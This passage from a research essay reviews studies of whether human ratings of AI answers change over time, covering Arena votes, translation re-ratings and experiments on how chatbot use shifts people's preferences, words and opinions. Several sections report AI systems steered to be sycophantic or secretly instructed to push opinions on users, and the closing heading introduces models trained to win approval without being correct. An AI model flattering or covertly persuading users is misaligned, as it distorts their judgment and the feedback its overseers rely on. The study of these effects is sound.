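No published study appears to have continued Chen and colleagues' series beyond August 2024. Arena reports that people had cast more than 82 million votes on its site by June 2026, but only a small part is public. Bakshi and colleagues use two releases that include the text of the answers, one of about 106,000 votes from June to August 2024 and one of about 136,000 from April to July 2025. They test how people judge related models, not whether voters became harsher. In February 2026, *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal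 Lotteries* still described the 2025 release as Arena's most recent. A summary of a 2026 talk (AI Engineer, 2026) mentions 5.5 million text votes going back to 2023 and discusses the "both are bad" button, but we can't tell from a count of votes how judgments of the same frozen pair changed.

The 2025 release could support a short extension. At the earlier pace, rejections of an unchanged pair would rise by about 5 points in three months, and researchers could read the prompts to check whether they had become harder. But the new interface launched partway through, and the data has no voter codes for following individuals. Identical prompts would also be hard to find because, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, people almost never gave the same prompt to different pairs of models.

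Later votes are harder to compare with the old ones because Arena has changed which votes it counts. In July 2025, it tightened its filter for repeated prompts, which now discards about 10 percent of votes, and in September it began excluding people with unusual voting patterns. Since May 2026, it has also counted votes from ordinary chats, but only when the user chose one answer over the other. Including these votes would lower the share of "both are bad" votes even if people's standards had not changed, so anyone extending the series would have to remove them first.

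## Studies that rate stored outputs a second time

Arena's visitors kept judging the same models, but they read new answers each time. Having people rate saved outputs again later is a more direct way to check whether their standards have changed. Researchers have done this with translations, summaries and chatbot answers, and the second rating often differs from the first. Most of them wanted to check whether the first rating was right, so they used better raters or showed more context. Those studies are good at finding mistakes, but they can't isolate changes in what people value.

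### A claim that a machine translated as well as people

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that Microsoft's system translated Chinese news as well as professional translators did, meaning that people's scores for the two sets of translations did not differ significantly.

Bilingual crowd workers read one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, then used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The best version of the system averaged 69.0, the human translations 68.5, and Google Translate 54.1.

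Hassan and colleagues also ran part of the evaluation three times, on the same sentences and with almost the same workers. The human translations came fourth in the first round and first in the other two, but they were never significantly better or worse than Microsoft's best systems. The parity finding was therefore repeatable, though all three rounds had the same weaknesses. The researchers did not compare raw scores between rounds because they considered it an open question whether such scores are comparable over time.

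Later in 2018, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (*Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*) had professional translators choose between the stored human and machine translations. Four translators judged accuracy against the Chinese text, and four judged only the quality of the English. They judged both single sentences and whole articles.

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) reports that when the translators judged the accuracy of single sentences, they preferred the machine translation 50 percent of the time, and neither side had a significant lead. For whole articles, they preferred the machine translation 37 percent of the time and the human translation 52 percent, and the rest were ties. When they judged only the English, the machine's share also fell, from 32 percent for single sentences to 22 percent for whole articles.

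In one article, the human translator always called an app "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different sentences. A rater who sees only one sentence can't notice that the name changes.

Läubli and colleagues found that even individual translators tended to favour the human version more when they saw whole articles, so differences in expertise or taste between raters can't explain the shift. The study covered only 55 articles, and the translators often disagreed with one another.

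*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) also found that about half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English. This is a problem because translated text tends to be simpler, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. In the study, two professional translators and three bilingual researchers ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations of 503 sentences. They read each article's sentences in order and could see the sentences before and after the one they were judging. The table gives the scores that Toral and colleagues calculated from the rankings, where higher is better.

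| Sentences and raters | Human | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Originally English, all raters | 0.77 | 1.06 |
| Originally Chinese, all raters | 1.94 | 1.20 |
| Originally Chinese, professional translators | 2.25 | 1.20 |
| Originally Chinese, bilingual researchers | 1.32 | 0.94 |

Microsoft's lead on the originally English sentences was not significant, and neither was the human translations' lead in the bilingual researchers' ratings. The comparison between professionals and others is tentative because there were only five raters. But the professionals agreed with each other more than the researchers did, and Toral and colleagues suggest that people without translation training are more tolerant of machine errors.

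They also reanalysed the original scores from Microsoft's crowd workers. When they kept only the sentences first written in Chinese, the human translations scored significantly higher than the machine translations. The result changed without any new ratings because it had depended on which sentences were in the test.

### Experts mark the errors

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) re-rated translations from WMT 2020, an annual translation competition. It covered ten sets of English–German translations and ten sets of Chinese–English translations, some by machines and some by people. Six professional translators for each language pair marked the errors they found, with the whole document available. The penalty was 5 points for a major error, 1 for most minor errors, and 25 for a passage too garbled to mark.

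Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and a separate group of professionals score the same translations from 0 to 6, which lets readers tell whether a change in rank came from the raters or the instructions. The table shows four of the translations whose ranks changed most.

| Translation | WMT's rank | Crowd workers, 0–6 score | Professionals, 0–6 score | Professionals, marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
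| English–German, human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| English–German, OPPO's system | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Chinese–English, human | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Chinese–English, DiDi's system | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The rank of the Chinese–English human translation depended mostly on who rated it. Crowd workers ranked it seventh and professionals second on the same scale, and it stayed second when professionals marked errors instead of using the scale. DiDi's system had already dropped to ninth when crowd workers used the new scale, so its fall doesn't depend on the raters' expertise. In WMT's original Chinese–English evaluation, raters had compared each translation with a human translation, not with the Chinese text.

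Linguists produced the English–German paraphrase by rewording an existing translation as much as possible. Freitag and colleagues think its low rank supports the view that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. Professionals could see that the freer wording was correct.

Crowd workers gave the best English–German human translation an average of 5.31 out of 6 and OPPO's system 5.03. The professionals gave them 5.16 and 3.79. If the first pair of scores had come from 2020 and the second from 2026, it would have looked as if people had come to like machine translation less.

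### Why these reversals show mistakes

The raters in these studies were mostly trying to judge the same thing: whether a translation conveyed the original meaning in good English. A worker who approved of a sentence containing "Twitter Move Car" did not know that the app's name had changed halfway through the article. If they saw the whole article, they would probably withdraw their approval because they already believed that a name should stay consistent.

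In the earlier equation for warm and accurate answers, the second round corrects g, the gap in accuracy that raters perceive. It gives no reason to think that w, the weight they give to another quality, has changed. A professional translator with the full article would have found the same inconsistency on the day of the first evaluation, so the passage of time does not explain the reversal either.

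This argument is weaker when the second raters are different people who may want different things. Professional translators may care more about natural phrasing than ordinary readers do, so part of the paraphrase's rise could reflect their taste. Similarly, if an expert prefers a plain chatbot answer simply because they dislike warmth, that doesn't prove the chatbot's users wrong. The article experiment is more convincing because the same translators tended to change their preference when they saw more.

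### Chatbot answers and summaries judged again

*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) describes a re-rating of chatbot answers from the helpful-harmless dataset that Anthropic published in 2022. Three members of the researchers' lab judged 160 pairs of answers, either choosing the better answer or marking both as good or both as bad. In 25 percent of the pairs, at least two of the three preferred the answer that the original annotator had rejected. All three gave different verdicts in fewer than 5 percent of the pairs.

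These reversals are harder to interpret than those in translation. The lab members decided for themselves what "better" meant, as the original annotators had. Some reversals may correct an error, such as a false claim that the first annotator missed. Others may reflect a different view on whether a blunt refusal is better than a gentle one. Ordinary inconsistency could also account for many of them, since people in the small three-day test repeated only 68 percent of their choices between chatbot answers. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the most widely used RLHF datasets rarely include two ratings of the same output by the same person, so researchers can't use the data to estimate that inconsistency and correct for it.

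The re-rating took place about two years after the data was released, so changing values could have played a part too. But the new raters were also specialists who knew the dataset well, while the original raters were annotators.

Different groups of raters can disagree this much even with no gap in time between their ratings. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports a test in which trained in-house annotators and outside annotators compared the same 209 pairs of answers. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70 percent of the pairs and chose opposite answers on 4.5 percent. On the remaining 25.5 percent, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner. If raters had to pick a winner, some of these pairs would show up as reversals.

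In early RLHF projects, the people who designed the task and the people who rated the outputs disagreed more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that when Ziegler and colleagues had researchers choose among four outputs, the researchers agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time, but with their paid annotators only 38 or 46 percent of the time, depending on the task. A later project by Stiennon and colleagues reached 77 percent, but the figures aren't directly comparable because it offered fewer options, which raises chance agreement. If the company changed data vendors during the year, that alone could change its ratings.

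*RLTHF* (2025) also changed 25 percent of the labels in Anthropic's dataset and 20 percent in the TL;DR summary dataset, but no person judged the outputs again. The researchers trained a reward model on all the human choices, then reversed every choice where the model scored the rejected output higher. A chatbot trained on the revised Anthropic labels beat its starting version 55.7 percent of the time, compared with 51.0 percent for one trained on the original labels. For summaries, the win rate rose from 59.4 to 60.2 percent.

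The researchers conclude that the procedure corrected more labels than it made wrong. But a reward model mostly learns what the majority chose. If most annotators mistook length for thoroughness, the procedure could wrongly change the labels of the few who noticed the padding. So we can't treat the matching 25 percent as confirmation of the lab's re-rating.

When the question is factual, a reversed label is easier to call an error. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) re-examined four datasets whose labels record whether one text is consistent with another. They took 160 examples from each and had four language models judge them. Where the models' combined verdict contradicted the original label, two of the researchers judged the example again without seeing the label or the verdict.

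| Task | Models contradicted the label | Researchers found the label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

In one example, a passage called Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. An annotator originally labeled the statement "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with the passage. The passage has not changed since then, and the label can be wrong without anyone's values having changed.

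Nahum and colleagues list fatigue, inattention, unclear guidelines and the subjectivity of some tasks as common causes of label errors. They probably undercounted the errors, because they did not recheck examples where the models agreed with the original label. They also judged the original label correct for more than half of the disputed summaries, so a model's disagreement with a label is a reason to recheck it but does not prove it wrong.

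### The same evaluations, run years later

A project called ReproNLP comes closest to testing the effect of time on ratings. University labs repeat older evaluations of language software with new raters. The organisers give them the original materials and try to keep the procedure as similar as possible. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) and *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) report the results from the last two rounds.

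The later raters nearly always gave lower average scores. Six of the older papers, published between 2018 and 2022, had asked raters for absolute judgments of quality, such as a score from 1 to 5. Labs repeated these evaluations nine times. Of the 47 average scores in the two reports that we can compare with the originals, 44 are lower, one is the same and two are higher.

This seems to support Chen and colleagues' finding that people became pickier. By 2024, many raters had presumably used far better software than the programs they were judging. But the labs also recruited different people, which can affect ratings as much as the passage of several years. The questions and answers that one program had written about children's stories averaged 4.71 out of 5 for readability in 2022, 4.52 at a lab in Bucharest in 2024, and 3.85 at a lab in Twente in 2025. Raters' standards are unlikely to have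 changed enough in a year to explain the drop from 4.52 to 3.85.

In a 2021 evaluation of meeting summaries, the original raters gave the reference summaries an average of 4.70 out of 5 for informativeness. Two labs repeated the test for the 2024 report, and one got 2.40 while the other got 4.60. Researchers may also be more likely to publish when their raters were generous. If so, a repeat would tend to give lower scores even if nobody's standards had changed.

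Relative judgments were more stable than absolute scores. In seven older papers that used relative judgments, later raters put two systems in the same order as the original raters in 45 of 52 comparisons, compared with 67 of 93 for absolute scores. In one study from 2021, people chose which of two paraphrases was closer in meaning to the original sentence. Their views hardly changed over about four years: on a scale from −100 to 100, the best program scored 58 in the original study and 57 in both repeats, and all four programs stayed in the same order.

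Arena's 2024 votes showed the same contrast between absolute and relative judgments. This does not rule out a change in taste, though such a change probably had little effect on the paraphrasing ratings, since the raters were judging meaning and not tone. Some relative judgments also failed to repeat. In a comparison of two summarizing programs, one lab confirmed the original winner, but another found that the other program won.

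Later raters aren't necessarily better informed, either. In a 2022 paper, two raters checked computer-written definitions of scientific terms and agreed that 16 percent of one program's definitions contained errors. In the 2025 report, two new raters put the figure at 57 percent. Belz and colleagues then had AI models do the same check. The models found errors in 25 percent and ranked the three programs in the same order as the 2022 raters had, so Belz and colleagues consider the original result more likely to be right.

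People can also understand the same instructions differently. In another 2022 paper, two researchers counted 79 repetitions in one program's texts. Belz and Thomson report that two people at another lab repeated the count and found 156.

### What changed between the two rounds

The table compares the first and second rounds of the main studies. The gaps are approximate because most run from one publication to another.

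| Second round | Gap | Raters | Instructions | Context shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Läubli and colleagues | Months | Crowd workers, then professional translators | Score one translation, then choose the better of two | Single sentences, then sentences and whole articles |
| Toral and colleagues | Months | Crowd workers, then translators and bilingual researchers | Score one translation, then rank three | Single sentences, then neighbouring sentences too |
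| Freitag and colleagues | Under a year | Crowd workers, researchers and translators, then professional translators only | Score from 0 to 100, then mark errors | For Chinese–English, a human translation, then the Chinese text |
| *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* | Two years | Annotators, then lab members | Choose the better answer, then the same with "both good" and "both bad" added | Same pairs |
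| Nahum and colleagues | Two to five years | Original annotators, then two of the researchers | Various labels, then a consistency score from 0 to 1 | Same texts |
| Belz and colleagues; Belz and Thomson | Two to six years | New raters at other labs | As similar as possible | As similar as possible |

None of the studies in the table changed only the date of the ratings. The ReproNLP studies come closest, but they used new raters from other labs, often only a handful, and none tested chatbot answers. No study appears to have had people re-rate the same chatbot answers after a year or more while keeping everything else the same. Chen and colleagues write that it "has not been examined" whether a comparison would get a different verdict later because the judges had changed.

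### The missing study

In such a study, researchers would store several hundred pairs of answers and show raters the same pairs in both years, with the same instructions and page layout. Some of the second-year raters would have taken part the first time. The others would be new, recruited in the same way as the first group.

Returning raters can show whether individuals have changed, but they have practised the task and may remember some of the answers. New raters have neither problem, though the people who sign up may differ from year to year. If both groups moved towards the warm answer by similar amounts, practice and memory would be unlikely explanations. If only the returning raters moved, taking part in the study may have changed them. If only the new raters differed from the first group, the researchers should suspect that different kinds of people signed up.

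The researchers would have to choose prompts whose answers don't go out of date. A recommendation for the best phone to buy may be excellent in January and wrong by December, so raters may mark it down the second time even if their standards haven't changed. Explanations of photosynthesis or comments on a fixed piece of writing would be safer.

Researchers would also have to show the answers in the same way both times. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) compared chatbot answers that appeared gradually on the screen with stored answers that appeared all at once. The stored answer won 22 percent of the 474 votes that picked a winner. When people rejected a text that had appeared all at once, they called it incomplete, superficial or incorrect, though the same text had done better when it appeared gradually. If the first-year raters had watched the answers being written and the second-year raters saw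 them all at once, approval could fall for reasons unrelated to the raters' values.

Recruiting people again after a long gap is feasible. *PRISM-X* (2026) went back to people who had scored chatbot replies for PRISM and showed them the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written the first time. 530 people said whether it still represented their preferences, and they could then edit it until it did.

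This measures what people say they want from a chatbot, which may not match how they vote. Seeing their old answer may also encourage them to stand by it. Many of the replies these participants scored are still in the PRISM dataset, so researchers could ask them to score those replies again without showing them their earlier scores, and have new participants score the same replies.

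## Experiments on how use changes the people who rate

Having people rate the same answers again can show that their judgments have changed, but not that chatbots changed them. Testing that requires controlling who uses which model. Several experiments have done this, and they show that use can change how much people enjoy a chatbot, which words they choose and what they believe. There is much less evidence on whether use changes people's standards for a good answer, which is what the company with the popular chatbot needs to know.

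### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials with 3,534 people in the UK. In one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session, then answered more questions roughly a month later.

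Everyone talked to some version of the same open model, Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers changed its warmth with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activations as it processed text:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here h stands for the activations at one layer of the model, v is the vector, and λ was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At positive values of λ, the model encouraged a relationship with the user by joking, claiming to have feelings and showing interest in the user's life. At negative values, it was formal and impersonal. The researchers randomly assigned each person a value of λ, a subject (emotional matters or UK policy), and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations.

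After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 for how likeable, engaging and helpful it was. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. The warm versions lost 0.17 points per session and the cold ones gained 0.19, so about half of the narrowing came from people who grew to find a cold chatbot more engaging.

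By contrast, helpfulness ratings stayed stable over the month and differed by only 0.2 points on average between the warm and cold versions.

Since each version of the model stayed the same, the narrowing must come from how a month of use changed people. They may have judged similar answers differently, or talked to the chatbot in ways that led to different answers. Either way, a company that tested each style for one session would overestimate how engaging users would find the warm one a month later. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train models on ratings of brief, isolated conversations.

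If the company's users respond as these participants did, warmth would raise their approval less as they got used to it. This habituation alone therefore wouldn't explain why approval rose from 70 to 80 percent while the answers were getting warmer.

People preferred λ = 0.5 to λ = 1, so more warmth was not always better. Steering also made the model more sycophantic. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 37 percent at λ = −1.5 to 89 percent at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trials used. Participants may therefore have been responding partly to the model agreeing with them. Because each person rated only one version, the trial can't show which of two answers they would have picked side by side after a month.

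### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish *liking*, the pleasure from an experience, from *wanting*, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but wanting can persist as liking falls, as when a gambler keeps playing with less and less enjoyment. Kirk and colleagues measured liking with the ratings of likeability and engagingness. Their main measure of wanting was *separation distress*, for which participants rated each week how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over.

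Separation distress averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with warmer ones. After adjusting for their initial answers, participants who had used a warm version for a month rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than those who had used a cold one. A single session with a warm version had no detectable effect a month later.

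Kirk and colleagues then compared each person's trends in liking and wanting.

| Trend over the month | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liking and wanting both rose | 45.2% |
| Liking and wanting both fell | 18.1% |
| Liking rose, wanting did not | 13.8% |
| Wanting rose, liking fell | 23.0% |

Kirk and colleagues treat the last pattern as a sign of dependency. About one more person showed it for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. The groups depend on the direction of each person's trend, so chance fluctuations probably put some people in the wrong group.

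People can want to continue without being glad that they want to, and the distress scores don't show whether participants endorsed their attachment. The growing wish to continue therefore isn't enough to show a value shift that first-session ratings miss, though a developer could argue that it is. A month with a warm version also had no measurable effect on participants' emotional or social health.

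Attachment that outlasts excitement isn't necessarily unhealthy, since long friendships and marriages often follow that course. Kirk and colleagues reply that healthy relationships deepen as the excitement fades, whereas their participants felt less understood by the chatbot each week. Most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, so some of it may have been ordinary sadness about that loss. These measures can't show whether the attachment is a value shift, and a developer should not train on it as if it were one.

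*Tailored to you* (2026) also found that people felt closer to a model and told it more about themselves as the sessions went on.

### Choosing a chatbot again

People may also want more of something because they have learned it is better than they expected. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned people to talk with one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their choice.

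Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to the AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person. The effect also appeared among people who had asked for a human. In that group, those who got the AI found it more supportive than they had expected, and those who got a person found the person less supportive than expected. Some of the change therefore looks like learning, although each participant had tried only one of the two.

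Shi and colleagues found that people rated AI support clearly above human support only if they had chosen the AI. But when the researchers had a language model score the empathy in the AI's messages, the scores did not differ between people who had wanted an AI and people who hadn't. A company whose users have all chosen a chatbot may therefore get higher ratings than the general public would give the same answers.

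Shi and colleagues also worked with OpenAI on a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Among those assigned to discuss personal topics, the share who would choose an AI for personal matters rose from 31.6 to 43.2 percent. Among those free to choose their topics, it rose from 24.9 to 34.4 percent. Among those assigned non-personal topics, it hardly changed (20.2 to 19.0 percent), so familiarity with ChatGPT alone was evidently not enough to raise it. The results don't show whether people acted on these stated preferences.

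### Words picked up from ChatGPT

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, studied words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve". An updated version covers 824,634 podcast episodes up to April 2026. The researchers kept only unscripted conversations so that people reading ChatGPT text aloud would not distort the results.

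Their method, synthetic control, estimates how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT. They combined other words, ones that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, into a weighted average that had followed the same course as "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The estimated effect in month t is

$$y_t - \sum_j w_j x_{j,t}$$

where y is the share of episodes containing "delve", x_j is the share containing comparison word j, and w_j is that word's weight.

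In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was 44 percent more common 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release than the comparison predicted (95 percent interval, 22 to 63 percent). Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so.

Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and later fell 15 percent below the predicted level in science and technology podcasts and 35 percent below it in a general sample. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid the word once it was widely known as a sign of AI writing, and newer models also used it less. "Meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their predicted levels.

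To test whether talking to a chatbot can change a person's vocabulary, the researchers had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with one. The chatbot used one of two synonyms at random, for example "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the other word 23 percent. When asked to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63 percent of the time. Only 3 percent had noticed the pattern in its vocabulary.

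So a model can change people's language without their noticing, at least for a few minutes. This resembles the covert influence that Colburn objects to, though few people would give up the word "mug" if they learned where they had picked it up. But the study mostly measured what people said, and people may use a word without giving higher ratings to answers that contain it. The decline of "delve" may be better evidence about standards, because if speakers drop a word that listeners might think came from AI, they are responding to what other people expect.

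### Learning a model's errors

Exposure can also change how people judge matters of fact. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) report experiments with 1,401 people. In one, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers classified sets as "more sad" 65 percent of the time.

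A new group of people then judged 300 sets each, giving their own answer every time before they saw the network's. They answered "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time before they had seen any of the network's answers, and 61.4 percent of the time in the last block of trials. People who saw other people's answers instead didn't become more biased. When the researchers presented the network's answers as a person's, participants still learned its bias, but to a lesser degree.

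The network exaggerated the original bias because its training data were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on random labels, 53 percent of them "more sad", it gave that answer every time. When the faces don't help predict the label, always guessing the more common label gives the most correct answers. Human ratings are noisy too, so if annotators favour warm answers 53 percent of the time, a chatbot trained to maximise their predicted approval could give warm answers far more often than that.

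In another task, participants estimated the percentage of dots moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, while working with one that overestimated the percentage raised their own estimates by about 2 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but Glickman and Sharot found the two effects equally large.

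A developer therefore can't dismiss a change in ratings just because a model caused it. Raters who have seen many good explanations may have become better at spotting a bad one. Asking raters how much the model influenced them won't show whether to dismiss the change, since people underestimated the influence that made their answers worse. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the effects last.

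### Opinions absorbed while writing

Writing assistants can change opinions as well. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue one side. People with an assistant expressed its view more in their posts and moved towards that view in a survey afterwards.

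*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two further experiments involving a total of 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of felonies, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of roughly half a point on a 1-to-5 scale, and says that people's views moved even if they did not accept the suggested text. One of the researchers told Scientific American that informing people of the assistant's bias, before or after they used it, did not help.

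*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they were choosing from ideas that an opinionated assistant had shown them, so they couldn't weigh good arguments that it left out.

These experiments measured opinions about society, not ratings of AI outputs, but opinions can affect ratings. Someone who has come to think that social media is good may judge an answer to be more accurate if it agrees. In the earlier equation for warm and accurate answers, that changes g, the perceived gap in accuracy, while the weights people give to warmth and accuracy stay the same. Because the warnings failed, a general notice that a chatbot may be biased is probably too weak a test for a company that wants to check whether users endorse a change. Showing users the arguments the chatbot left out would be a better test.

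### Feedback among many users

If models learn from people who have learned from models, the effects could build up across a population. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which N − 1 users and one AI all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user combines their own observations with the AI's estimate, which they treat as independent evidence. But the AI has already learned from the users, so the users count some of their own evidence twice.

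Suppose the AI gives weight λ₁ to each user's stated belief, and each user gives weight λ₂ to the AI's. (This λ has nothing to do with the steering values.) Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone eventually reaches the truth if

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 \le 1$$

and that otherwise they become certain of something false. With 100 users and weights of 0.05, the left side is 0.25 and the group finds the truth. With weights of 0.2 it is 4, and the group locks in an error. The model leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users. Qiu and colleagues say that it is an open question how such forces interact with the loop.

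They looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a log of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, the trend turned more sharply downward on all three dates when the site switched to a new model version.

Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, diversity on these subjects fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. For the most active 1 percent of users, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a loss of diversity after the updates, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and aren't sure why the drops occurred. People may have brought different tasks to the new models. The log contains prompts, not ratings, so even a real loss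 of diversity wouldn't show that people had come to judge answers alike.

### Effects that failed to appear or soon faded

People can rate an AI's advice highly without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

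Participants rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but the amounts they chose to give didn't differ significantly. The average was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. The result doesn't rule out a modest effect, because the margin of error for the AI compared with no advice runs from about £10 less to about £1 more.

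Among advisers who named a figure, the AI and the people also recommended almost the same donation (£36.70 and £35.90), so there was little reason for participants' donations to differ by adviser. By contrast, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested a model that researchers had instructed to solicit donations, and the model raised more real money than professional canvassers did. Models can therefore change what people do, but people's approval of a model's advice is poor evidence that the advice changed what they did.

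Some effects fade quickly. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 US adults reasoned about decisions, some of them with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Those who talked to a chatbot gave more priority to personal concerns than those who saw AI material without interacting. The shift had receded by the next task. A rating collected right after a conversation could therefore reflect priorities that the person won't hold for long.

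### Habituation, learned norms and changed beliefs

Suppose a user's ratings change after a year of talking to a warm chatbot. They may have become habituated, so a kind opening pleases them less than it once did. They may have learned a norm, and now think a proper answer opens kindly, whoever writes it. Or they may have changed a belief, and now think, for example, that friendly answers contain fewer mistakes. If researchers ask for ratings again under new conditions, the results should differ depending on which explanation is right.

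| What changed | After some weeks without chatbots | After learning how accurate warm answers are |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The old reaction largely returns | Little change |
| A learned norm | The expectation lasts while other people share it | Little change |
| A belief about accuracy | The belief lasts until new evidence arrives | Ratings change if the belief was false |

These are only tendencies. Habits can fade slowly, and a norm may weaken if people held it only because they thought warm answers were more accurate.

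In Kirk and colleagues' trial, engagingness ratings fell while helpfulness ratings stayed stable, which fits habituation well. A month of use also changed participants' beliefs. Those who used a warm version of the AI scored 4.9 points higher on a scale of belief that AI is really conscious than those who used a cold one. A single session had no detectable effect.

Participants also placed the warm versions 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend. The difference had formed by the end of the first week and then held steady. Seeing a chatbot as more of a friend could affect people's standards, because a curt two-line answer seems rude from a friend but not from a tool like a calculator. However, participants were describing their own chatbot, so the trial doesn't show whether they came to expect friendliness from other models or from people.

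### What would show a norm formed through use

A study that claims to have found such a norm should first show that people broadly agree about what a good answer contains and expect others to agree. It isn't enough that many users each happen to like warm answers. Researchers can ask each rater which of two answers they prefer and which one they think most of their colleagues would call better. A person who prefers the plain answer but correctly predicts that everyone else will choose the warm one has recognised a norm without sharing the taste.

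The norm must also depend on exposure. People randomly assigned to a warm chatbot should come to expect warmth more than people assigned to a plain one.

If using a chatbot has taught people a new norm for good answers, they should also apply it to outputs from other sources. Heavy users of a warm chatbot who mark down a plain email from a colleague, or a plain answer from an unfamiliar model, have learned something about good answers in general. They may just miss their own chatbot's usual manner if they mark down only that chatbot when it turns plain.

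The podcast study comes closest to meeting the first two conditions, since words typical of ChatGPT spread through a population and the accompanying experiment used random assignment. But it measured how people speak more than how they judge other people's speech. The trial by Kirk and colleagues had random assignment and repeated ratings, but each participant used a chatbot on their own and rated only that chatbot.

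A study that met all three conditions could assign whole workplaces to a warm or a plain chatbot for six months, because norms form among people who deal with one another. Before and after, everyone would judge the same stored answers, some written by people and some by models that nobody in the study had used, with the sources hidden. The researchers would also include colleagues who never used the chatbot. If their judgments also changed, the expectation would probably have spread from person to person.

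Such a study would have to be large, because people in the same office influence one another. Suppose it recruited 40 offices of 25 people, with a correlation of 0.05 between judgments in the same office. By the earlier formula for grouped annotators, the 1,000 people would count as about 455 independent ones. If each person judged one pair of answers, the difference between the warm and plain groups would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Having each person judge more pairs would reduce the noise in that person's results, but the researchers would need more offices to reduce the error from differences between offices.

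## When models learn to exploit raters' weaknesses

Even if the company learned that its users had come to expect warmth through a year of use, it wouldn't know whether the warmth also made them miss mistakes. It could find out by comparing approval with correctness on questions it already knew the answers to. Researchers have made this comparison and found that training on approval can make answers more convincing without making them better. Most experiments on the problem used small models, simulated users or single conversations, so they provide little evidence of how often it happens in products.

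### Convincing answers that were wrong

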